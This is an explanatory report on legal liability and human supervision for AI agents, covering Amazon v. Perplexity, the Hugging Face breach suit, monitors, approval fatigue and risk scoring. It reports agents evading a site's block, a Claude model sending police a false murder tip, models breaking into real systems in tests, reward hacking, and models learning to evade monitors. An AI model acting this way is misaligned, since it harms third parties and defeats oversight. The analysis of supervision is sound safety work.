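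### Is a company bound by its chatbot, and a customer by an agent?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on the airline's website said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had been negligent and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

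The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, though its reasoning would apply easily to a company whose agent promises a customer a refund. It applies less clearly to a user's own agent, because Air Canada had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and customers had good reason to believe it.

US law had rules for automated contracts long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Under the act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be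 bound.

Attribution is easy if the agent orders what the user asked for. If the user asked for one printer and the agent ordered ten, the shop will point out that the order came from the customer's account and the customer chose to use an agent. The customer will say they never agreed to ten. The 1999 act lets a person undo some errors they make while dealing with someone else's program if they had no chance to correct them, but it doesn't clearly help a person whose own program made the error. The drafters had in mind programs that followed fixed rules, and courts have had little opportunity to apply the act to agents that choose what to buy.

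### When is access unauthorised?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), from the 1980s. A website owner who sues under its most common provision must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorisation, and obtained information by doing so. The owner must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of responding to the access.

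The obvious difficulty with browsing agents is that the user may have permission to use an account while the agent's developer doesn't. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the leading earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a site that combined people's social media contacts, and users gave it their Facebook logins. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Facebook could still refuse the company access, and that the company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing after it received a cease-and-desist letter. The ruling seemed to give websites a strong legal argument against agents until Amazon used it against Perplexity.

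### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. When a user asks its agent to find something on Amazon, the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in the store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it blocked the agent on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity evaded the block with an update within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the agent identified itself. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* of refusing to operate transparently.

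Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the CFAA and a similar California law. Amazon argued in its complaint that trespass is still unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called this bullying. It said Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

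Perplexity's main defence was that its agent merely stands in for the user. It compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, and argued that software has no intent beyond what the user tells it to do. Amazon replied that an agent acting autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers is very different from a browser that displays pages. On this view, a developer bears more responsibility when its agent decides more for itself.

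In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, after indicating that it was a close call. She ordered Perplexity to stop its agent from making purchases on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, a lawyer called her ruling "a shockingly poor effort". The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal. Stockopedia reported that at the hearing in June, one judge suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that it used to enter Amazon's computers, and another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

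The judges didn't need to answer that question. On 4 August they lifted the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote in the opinion that the CFAA applies to a person or company that accesses a computer, and that the agent is a tool. He concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the agent's help. Perplexity's servers exchange information with the user's computer but, on the evidence before the court, never contact Amazon's servers. *Power Ventures* didn't settle who accesses the site, because the court in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook.

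Smith also worried that, under Amazon's interpretation, prosecutors might be able to charge Perplexity's customers with helping it commit a crime, and he doubted that Congress intended this. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts interpret any real ambiguity against liability. The judges also thought Amazon had only weak evidence of harm, such as the possibility that the agent would miss the best price.

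Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reported that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

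At a hearing on 20 November, the judge in Amazon's suit against Perplexity indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims.

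### How far does the ruling protect developers?

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the August decision may give AI developers some protection. That protection may depend on where the agent runs. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer that contacts the website directly, so a website could more easily argue that OpenAI gained access. Smith expressly left open cases where a developer controls its agent differently, and claims outside hacking law.

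The case also concerned shopping that users had asked for. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare prices and it breaks into a shop's database instead. If the user counts as the one accessing the website and the developer only supplied a tool, then the user didn't intend the break-in and the developer may not have accessed anything. Extending the ruling's reasoning to actions users didn't ask for could therefore leave nobody liable for hacking, though the ruling doesn't require this result.

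Websites can still rely on their terms of service, as Amazon did when it blocked Meta's Muse after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon from Muse. Constantin reports Amazon's argument that food delivery apps and online travel agencies have the same duty to respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon can enforce its terms by blocking an agent or closing an account, without having to prove that anyone committed a crime.

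### Can OpenAI blame its agents?

The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack does not involve a customer. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It is seeking a court order that would bar OpenAI's agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission and require safer development practices. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged a serious incident but called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

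LASST argues that developers can't escape the consequences of unsafe decisions by claiming that "an AI did it", according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. OpenAI set the test and ran the agents, so it can't say, as Perplexity did, that a user was in charge. But California's anti-hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission, which raises the same problem as the Philadelphia tip. LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off safety filters and then supervised the agents poorly. If true, this would be good evidence that OpenAI was careless, but weaker evidence that it knew the agents were accessing a computer without permission.

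LASST must also show that it has a right to sue, since Hugging Face, whose computers the agents attacked, isn't taking part. LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. It says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that staff time spent responding to an unfair practice can count as such a loss. LASST's argument is therefore plausible, but a court could still reject it before deciding anything about AI agents.

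### What can regulators do?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a practice that misleads consumers even if the company didn't mean to mislead them. It can also act against an unfair practice that causes substantial injury consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened an inquiry into AI companies in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. The next day, Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported that the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violation.

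In mid-October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, the latest step it has confirmed. The subpoenas cover documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing could matter as much as the incidents, since a customer who bought an agent because its maker exaggerated its safety is an ordinary consumer, unlike a police department that received a false tip.

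Broader lawsuits are also under way. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes a November suit that cites agents' attacks on websites and seeks a court order halting the most advanced AI development. Florida and a group of eight other states have separately sued OpenAI, mainly over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. These cases could restrict developers, but they are unlikely to settle who pays when someone's agent makes a mistaken purchase.

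### Is EU law clearer?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, while in the US that question is still open. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely.

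The directive would have helped few victims of the incidents known so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of data not used for work at all. A developer could be liable under it if an agent wiped someone's family photographs, but not if the agent wasted a police department's time or sent money to the wrong account. Victims of mistakes it doesn't cover depend mostly on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make claims about careless use of AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it.

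EU law handles intent no better than US law. The EU directive on attacks against computer systems requires member states to punish intentional access without permission. A company can also be liable if its poor supervision allowed a person under its authority to commit the offence, but an AI agent isn't such a person. Shoppers are better off in the EU than in the US, though, because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, including when their agent chose badly.

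### What is a user's exposure today?

For a US user who lets an agent shop, the most likely problem is an unwanted bill. It is well settled that a program can form a contract, but courts have not yet tested how far users can get out of one because their agent misunderstood them. The shop's return policy will often matter more than the law.

Bank transfers carry more risk. Federal law limits a customer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not when the customer gave the login to the person who made them. Courts haven't decided whether this exception covers giving a login to an agent, or how the law applies if a hostile page then takes control of the agent. The new bank contracts that treat everything an agent does as authorised may not settle this, because customers can't sign away their rights under that law.

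Someone who gives an agent an ordinary task without knowing it will break the law is unlikely to face criminal charges. The risk rises once the user finds out. If a user sees that an agent is getting into private records and lets it continue, a prosecutor can cite that decision. A website's warning that the agent isn't welcome could similarly make an accidental breach of contract deliberate, though the Ninth Circuit's reasoning makes a hacking charge over ordinary shopping unlikely.

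The user who leaves an agent running with its own accounts and rarely checks on it probably faces the most legal risk. Such a user may know too little about the agent's actions to be guilty of a crime, but if the agent injures someone or damages their property, that ignorance could be the strongest evidence of negligence.

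## Can people keep supervising agents as their number grows?

A user who wants to show reasonable care has to supervise their agents. This is fairly easy with one agent and enough free time, but much harder with twenty, and a company that tests models may run the same exercise thousands of times. Supervision can keep up only if most of it needs no human attention, or if people review only the few actions that matter.

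### What can each form of supervision catch?

| Form of supervision | What it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watching live | Mistakes nobody foresaw, if the person reacts in time | A person's full attention |
| Confirmation steps | Bad actions at the points where the agent has to wait | A few seconds each, plus the agent's waiting time |
| Limits set in advance | Anything outside the limit, at any hour | Useful actions that the limit also blocks |
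| Automatic monitors | Actions that resemble problems the developer has thought of | Computing, and false alarms |
| Reading logs afterwards | Problems that got past everything else, after the harm is done | Storage, searching and loss of privacy |

A person watching Claude live can see that it shouldn't send the police an invented witness statement, even if no rule forbids it. But they have to be looking at that moment, and an agent can fill in and submit a short form in seconds. A person who watches every step also saves little time by using an agent.

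Confirmation steps need a person's attention only at certain points, so they work only if the agent stops at the right ones. They failed when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form too early because it expected one more screen.

Limits set in advance take almost no effort per action and work when nobody is watching, but somebody has to set them correctly. After its models broke into real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents that can't solve a task often look for another way to finish it. The company wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). The factual version was false in all four of Anthropic's incidents. An instruction still applies when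 somebody has misconfigured the network.

An automatic monitor is a program, often another language model, that checks what an agent does. Anthropic built one in August 2026 that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags something, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

False alarms can make a monitor like this disruptive. If it wrongly blocks 1% of an agent's actions, independently of each other, a task with 100 actions has a 63% chance of being interrupted at least once. A monitor that ends the whole task each time it blocks an action would stop most tasks of that length from finishing. False alarms matter less in a hacking test, where the developer can start another run.

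Reviewing logs takes less work if people read only a sample, but a sample can easily miss rare problems. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company that reviews a random 10% of its runs has a 10% chance of seeing a problem that occurred in one run, and about a 52% chance of seeing at least one of seven bad runs.

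### How many agents can one person approve?

Suppose each agent asks for 20 confirmations an hour, and a person takes 10 seconds to read and answer each one. One agent then takes up 200 seconds of that person's hour, which is full at:

3,600 / (20 × 10) = 18 agents

Ten seconds may be enough to check the time of a restaurant booking, but not to compare a draft email with the conversation it belongs to. If each confirmation takes a minute, one person can supervise at most three agents. Requests also arrive unevenly, so agents would be left waiting for confirmation well before the person's hour was full, and the person would feel pressure to hurry.

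A person with 18 agents would answer 2,880 confirmations in an eight-hour day. If one in 1,000 were harmful, the person would need to refuse about three, and someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time. Reading carefully is hard to keep up under those conditions. Meta warned developers that users may approve harmful actions without reading them. Victoria Song, who reviewed AI browsers, was annoyed by how often they asked for confirmation. Asking more often may therefore protect users less.

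Having agents ask their supervisor fewer questions helps more than speeding up the answers. If each agent asked only twice an hour, about actions that are hard to reverse, one person could spend 30 seconds on each question and supervise 60 agents. OpenAI's cloud browser follows roughly this approach. The approach works only if the agent, or preferably the software around it, can identify which actions are hard to reverse.

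### Do people stop checking?

Some of the best evidence about approval habits comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software. By default, Claude Code makes the user approve each action, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study. Users can turn this off. New users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. People with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, a website about AI research.

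Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between one message from its user and the next. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reproduces Anthropic's main findings, describes experienced users as no longer reviewing each action and intervening only when needed.

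This isn't necessarily careless. Someone who knows where the agent tends to go wrong may do better by watching for those mistakes than by approving hundreds of harmless steps. The extra interruptions also suggest that experienced users were still paying attention. Anthropic notes that part of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences. Users who reach 750 sessions are also not typical, since people who had a bad experience with the agent may have stopped using it earlier.

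The study can't show whether people noticed the actions they should have stopped. To find out, a researcher could insert a few clearly wrong actions into ordinary sessions on a test system, then compare the share people catch in their tenth session with the share they catch in their 750th. This would also test directly for approval fatigue, whereas a rise in automatic approval could come equally from fatigue or from well-founded trust.

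Anthropic's own engineers also intervened less over time, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, so this drop is weak evidence of fatigue among the engineers.

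Claude Code also works for longer between messages than it used to, at least in its longest turns. The top 0.1% lasted less than 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes in January 2026. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so users could usually still check the work within a minute.

Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells Claude Code and benefits when customers use it more freely. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. As Anthropic acknowledges, this measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. It is also weak evidence of how much supervision the model needs, because the model fails half the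 time and the estimate doesn't cover the damage from those failures.

Programmers can usually approve an agent's actions automatically without much risk, because they keep earlier versions of their files and can restore one if the agent makes a mistake. Automatic approval would be much riskier on the web, where an agent may send a message or submit an application that nobody can take back. Many of the first people to use browser agents will have learned their habits from programming.

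The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, had given up almost all supervision. By the operator's own account, it consisted mostly of replies five to ten words long. The agent did ask questions, at least at first, but the operator told it not to. One anonymous hobbyist is no guide to how most people behave, but a confirmation step can't help much when the operator doesn't want to be asked.

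### How long did problems go unnoticed?

Claude sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later and told the police 81 days after it was sent, going by the dates in The Pulse of NH. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police were unaware of the tip until then, and afterwards found it in their website's records, marked as spam. So they had the evidence the whole time but no reason to look for it. If Anthropic's automated test kept running until the company discovered the tip, Claude had ten more weeks in which it could have repeated the mistake.

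Anthropic took even longer to find one of its break-ins. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not learn of it until August. While collecting records that METR had requested for its independent investigation, Anthropic found transcripts that its July search had missed.

The UK AI Security Institute noticed its agents' attacks on real people after three days, which is much shorter than 72 days but still a long time for an agent that can send a message in seconds. The institute's staff were watching live traffic, whereas Anthropic found the tip and the January break-in by reviewing old transcripts. In its July report, Anthropic accepted that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal its earlier incidents sooner.

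These delays probably understate the problem, since they come only from cases that somebody eventually found. Victims won't always notice either. A company may look for the cause of a broken database, but a police department probably won't ask where one more strange tip came from.

Faster detection also helps third parties only if somebody tells them. Anthropic contacted the police nine days after finding the Philadelphia tip and met them the next day. The company now intends to publish separate reports on its models' behaviour more often, in addition to the risk reports it issues every three to six months. A direct call would be much more useful than either kind of report to a police department in the middle of an investigation.

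### Searching the logs

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for other things its agents had done, Reuters reported. If all of this were plain text, a person reading nonstop would need more than 60 million years to finish it. Much of it presumably isn't text that anyone needs to read, but people can examine only the small part that software selects for them. Even with that help, OpenAI expected the review to take months. The company acknowledged that in some cases its models had used internet access in unintended ways or had lacked what it now considers the ideal restrictions.

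Anthropic's July search relied on an AI agent because the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Its much larger September search flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts for Claude to review. At one minute per transcript, a person working full time would have needed about 85 years to review the flagged ones.

The September search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious. That is a good sign, but four incidents are a small test. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so the search may have found them more easily than it would find an unfamiliar kind of incident.

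The log search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, but this isn't a rate of misbehaviour because Claude had little or no opportunity to break into anything in most of the transcripts. It would be fairer to divide the four incidents by the number of times Claude attempted similar hacking exercises. Anthropic confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one in five runs of the UK institute's test, roughly 25 million times the figure from the log search. Neither figure measures how often Claude would misbehave during everyday tasks such as booking a table.

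### Can software do most of the supervising?

The case for automatic monitors is that they can check the ten-thousandth action as carefully as the first, and they should be cheaper than human reviewers. Someone who earns $30 an hour costs about 8 cents for each ten-second confirmation. If a monitor reads 2,000 tokens per action at $1 per million tokens, each check costs 0.2 cents, or about a fortieth as much. Prices vary, but a monitor that reads only the proposed action and the user's request should usually cost less than the agent, which has to read whole pages.

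Monitors can also let one person supervise more agents. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour, and a monitor flags 1% of them for a person who spends a minute reviewing each. That person could supervise 30 agents. If the monitor flags only 0.1%, the person could supervise 300. Human attention still limits the number of agents, but the limit now depends mainly on how often the monitor flags an action.

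By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on every task that the software flagged. Anthropic says problems began to outpace its ability to filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged over 10% of those in use, and restored them only after they were repaired. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. People who review a monitor's alarms about live agents could face the same backlog, although Anthropic's reviewers were checking training tasks.

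The Tribune reported that Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every case in its October report when the company tested them. This is the most encouraging result for web access. The cases included false forms and bypassed fees as well as security flaws, so monitors can evidently catch more than hacking.

However, the test covers only known cases and does not measure how many harmless actions the tools would block. A tool that blocked every web form would also have stopped the Philadelphia tip, but it would have stopped every restaurant booking as well. A more convincing test would mix incidents the tools' designers had never seen with many ordinary errands, and would report both misses and false alarms. Monitors can also miss harmful actions, especially when an agent's written reasoning makes them sound harmless.

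Developers also have to be careful about using monitors in training. A model that is penalised whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid being caught rather than to avoid the bad behaviour, which would make the monitor less useful. Anthropic says it modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion.

A harder problem is that nobody has to use a monitor. An OpenClaw agent runs on its operator's computer, so the operator decides what checks to install. If the agent uses a commercial model, the company supplying it can still inspect the requests it receives. But MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so none of them could see everything the agent did. If the operator downloads a model and runs it at home, no company receives the requests. A monitor may be cheap enough for a hobbyist, but an operator who won't take the time to answer an agent's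 questions may not take the time to install one.

When nobody supervises an agent, the people and systems it contacts become the last safeguard. A spam filter caught the Philadelphia tip, and a software maintainer refused malicious code that an agent tried to add during the UK institute's test. The maintainer had never agreed to supervise anyone's AI. If unsupervised agents become common, people like him will have to spend more time checking what agents send them, without benefiting from the agents' work.

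### Does competition wear supervision down?

Some people fear that supervision will decline even if everyone involved values it. Removing a confirmation step makes a company's product faster, and customers notice, while people who don't use the product bear much of the added risk. Competitors then remove the same step to keep up.

Agents are spreading in programming. Anthropic reports that coding agents are active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they were in late 2025, and that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At 20 confirmations an hour, the average user would have to answer 400 a week. But people may be adopting agents because agents have become more reliable, so rapid adoption doesn't prove that supervision has become worse. Outside programming, agents were still rare when Anthropic published its autonomy study in February. The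 number of agents isn't yet what makes supervision difficult for most people who want help with errands on the web.

There is some direct evidence that people can choose convenience over caution. Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 that its employees found more usable, even though it did slightly worse in safety tests. The company's training tasks also grew faster than its ability to check them, which is consistent with the company rushing.

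But Anthropic has also slowed itself down. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October. These are the company's own accounts, but they describe expensive decisions, and it made several of them before its break-ins became public.

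The spring effort mainly aimed to protect Anthropic's own systems, including its models and its customers' data. The company later admitted that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where strangers' computers were at risk. Even a developer that spends heavily on security may focus first on risks to itself and its customers.

Anthropic has also called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate the pace of development. It might benefit if its competitors slowed down, but a company would have less reason to call for coordination if it expected to keep up careful supervision alone without falling behind.

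Competition can also favour supervision. A customer whose agent orders ten printers may complain or switch to another product, and banks have refused access to outside agents partly because they can't tell what a customer has approved. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to keep the checks that protect their users' money. They have much weaker reasons to keep checks that protect a police department or a volunteer programmer, who aren't their customers and may never learn which company's model was involved. If competition weakens supervision, it will probably weaken these checks first.

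If people began supervising agents less, default settings would be one of the earliest places to see it. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and even very experienced users kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions. If browser agents stopped asking by default before submitting a form, many users would probably never turn that request back on.

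## How are the risks weighed against the benefits?

Whether a browser agent should ask before it submits a form depends on how much harm asking prevents and how much of the user's time it takes. A company deciding whether its staff may use agents makes the same comparison on a larger scale. There is no agreed method for making this comparison. Some people compare the agent with what would have happened without it, some score each risk, and some sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. Developers often release an agent to a few customers before everyone else. Each method leaves something out, most often the effects on people who never chose to use an agent.

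### What would have happened without the agent?

Marginal risk is the harm that web access adds to what would have happened without it:

Marginal risk = expected harm with the agent − expected harm without it

The harm without the agent is the baseline, and the answer depends heavily on which one people choose. Suppose an agent fills in insurance claims and makes a harmful mistake in 30 of every 10,000. With invented rates for the alternatives, the comparison looks like this:

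| Without the agent | Harmful mistakes per 10,000 claims | Marginal risk of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody files the claims | 0 | 30 more |
| The user files them with help from a search engine | 20 | 10 more |
| A human assistant files them | 40 | 10 fewer |

An agent's risks and benefits both depend on the baseline. The same agent can look dangerous, slightly worse than average or safer than a person. If nobody would have filed the claims otherwise, the agent's benefit is all the money the user recovers. If a human assistant would have filed them, the benefit is only the assistant's saved wages. A company selling an agent might be tempted to compare its mistakes with an assistant's and its benefits with doing nothing, which would make the agent look better than using either baseline for both.

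The right baseline for the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police is no tip, because Claude's tip added to the false tips police get from people and didn't replace any of them. The baseline for an agent that collects professors' phone numbers is a person with a search engine, so the added risk is mostly that a fraudster can research more victims.

A per-task comparison can miss that kind of increase. If an agent makes half as many harmful mistakes per claim as a person, but people file three times as many claims because the agent makes filing easy, total harm rises by half.

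Weighing the risks against the benefits can miss mistakes that many agents make at once. Ten thousand agents may share one model and so make the same mistake at the same time, whereas ten thousand human assistants would make different mistakes on different days. Stein warns that a single bad update to a widely used model could cause failures in many places at once, and that agents withdrawing money simultaneously could set off a bank run. But he says such structural risks are mostly theoretical and haven't materialised yet.

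### What is a dollar of saved time worth?

Suppose a task saves the user $1 of time, and 1 task in 10,000 causes harm. If *h* is the average cost of a harm in dollars, the expected net gain per task is:

1 − *h* / 10,000

If each harm costs $5,000, the expected cost is 50 cents and the net gain is 50 cents. At $20,000, the expected cost is $2 and the net loss is $1. The agent breaks even at $10,000.

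All these numbers are invented. The real ones are hard to find because developers haven't published a rate of harm per task, and the average cost may depend on a few very bad cases. Suppose 99 harms in 100 cost $100 each, and the other one costs $2 million. The average is then just over $20,000. A developer who has seen 50 harms has about a 60% chance of never having seen a $2 million one. In that case, the developer would estimate a net gain of 99 cents per task when the true figure is a loss of about a dollar.

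The result also depends on who is harmed. If the harm falls entirely on a third party, the user still gains $1 per task, however large the harm is. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. The user has no selfish reason to stop, even when the agent does more harm than good overall.

Users also have too little incentive to adopt safeguards that protect strangers. A quick confirmation costs about 8 cents of the user's time. If harms cost $20,000 on average and the confirmation prevents half of them, it cuts expected harm from $2 to $1 per task, a saving of more than twelve times its cost. But if strangers bear the harm, the user gets none of that benefit. Even with the confirmation, the task makes a small overall loss, because it saves $1 of time and costs $1.08 in remaining harm and attention. The confirmation would have to prevent more than 54% of harms to make the task worthwhile.

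One remedy is to charge the user or the developer for the average harm per task. At $5,000 per harm, a charge of 50 cents per task would raise enough to compensate every victim and still leave the user 50 cents better off. At $20,000, the charge would be $2, and nobody would pay that to save $1. This is the right outcome, because the average harm would exceed the benefit. Liability law and compulsory insurance could have a similar effect, but only if victims find out what happened and can trace it to an agent, and many can't. Meta's free cover for its Muse agent doesn't help these victims, because it protects the customer against a bad purchase.

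Even a net benefit may not satisfy the people who are harmed. If users gain $10,000 over 10,000 tasks and one stranger loses $5,000, the net gain is $5,000, but the stranger receives none of it and never agreed to the arrangement.

A single task can also affect many strangers. One of Anthropic's research models scanned roughly 9,000 targets in a hacking test before it broke into a company's application, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Most of the targets' owners probably lost nothing, but counting only the break-in as harm leaves out any time their security staff spent on the scan.

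### How does an organisation score a malicious website?

Most organisations don't know the rates they would need for such a sum, so they often score risks from 1 to 5 instead. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a method for scoring the risks of agents this way, called the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

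An organisation first lists what its agent can do, such as search the internet or make payments, and looks up the risks of each ability in a register. It then scores each risk for impact and likelihood. The organisation needs safeguards for any risk that reaches its thresholds on both scores.

Khoo and colleagues assess Researcher, an imaginary company's agent that searches the web and writes reports. One of its 38 possible risks is prompt injection from a malicious website. They give this an impact of 4, because a hijacked agent could do damage beyond the system itself and hurt the company's reputation. They give it a likelihood of 5, because attackers have already done it in several real cases and don't need access to the company's system. Both scores exceed the company's thresholds, which are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so it has to act.

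The register then lists three safeguards:

- a filter that looks for injected instructions
- "escape filtering" of web content before it enters the prompt
- a search service that returns results in a fixed structure, so that the agent doesn't have to scrape whole pages

According to Khoo and colleagues, ten of the 38 risks pass the thresholds, and these call for 17 safeguards. But their list of ten includes two risks that they score well below the thresholds and two whose numbers don't appear in the register. These errors may be left over from an earlier version. They don't affect the malicious-website entry, but a company that copied the list would protect itself against some of the wrong risks.

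The method is useful for making sure that nobody forgets a risk, but much less useful for deciding whether web access is worth having, because the score leaves out the benefits. An agent that saves a hospital thousands of hours gets the same score for the risk from malicious websites as one that has no practical use.

The likelihood score is also too coarse to show progress. Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's browser tests, but both models would probably get a 5 if that score means attackers have done it before and can do it easily.

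The impact scores mostly reflect the company's position. Khoo and colleagues give Researcher an impact of only 2 for revealing personal information, since anything it finds must already be public, which limits the company's liability. This marginal-risk argument counts only the risk the agent adds beyond that of a search engine. It makes sense for the company, but it doesn't account for the effect on a person whose scattered details the agent has gathered in one place.

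Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that risk remains after an organisation adds the safeguards. A filter trained on old attacks may miss new ones, and two abilities can be more dangerous together than the score for either suggests, as in the lethal trifecta. They also say they haven't yet tested the framework empirically.

### Can anyone undo it?

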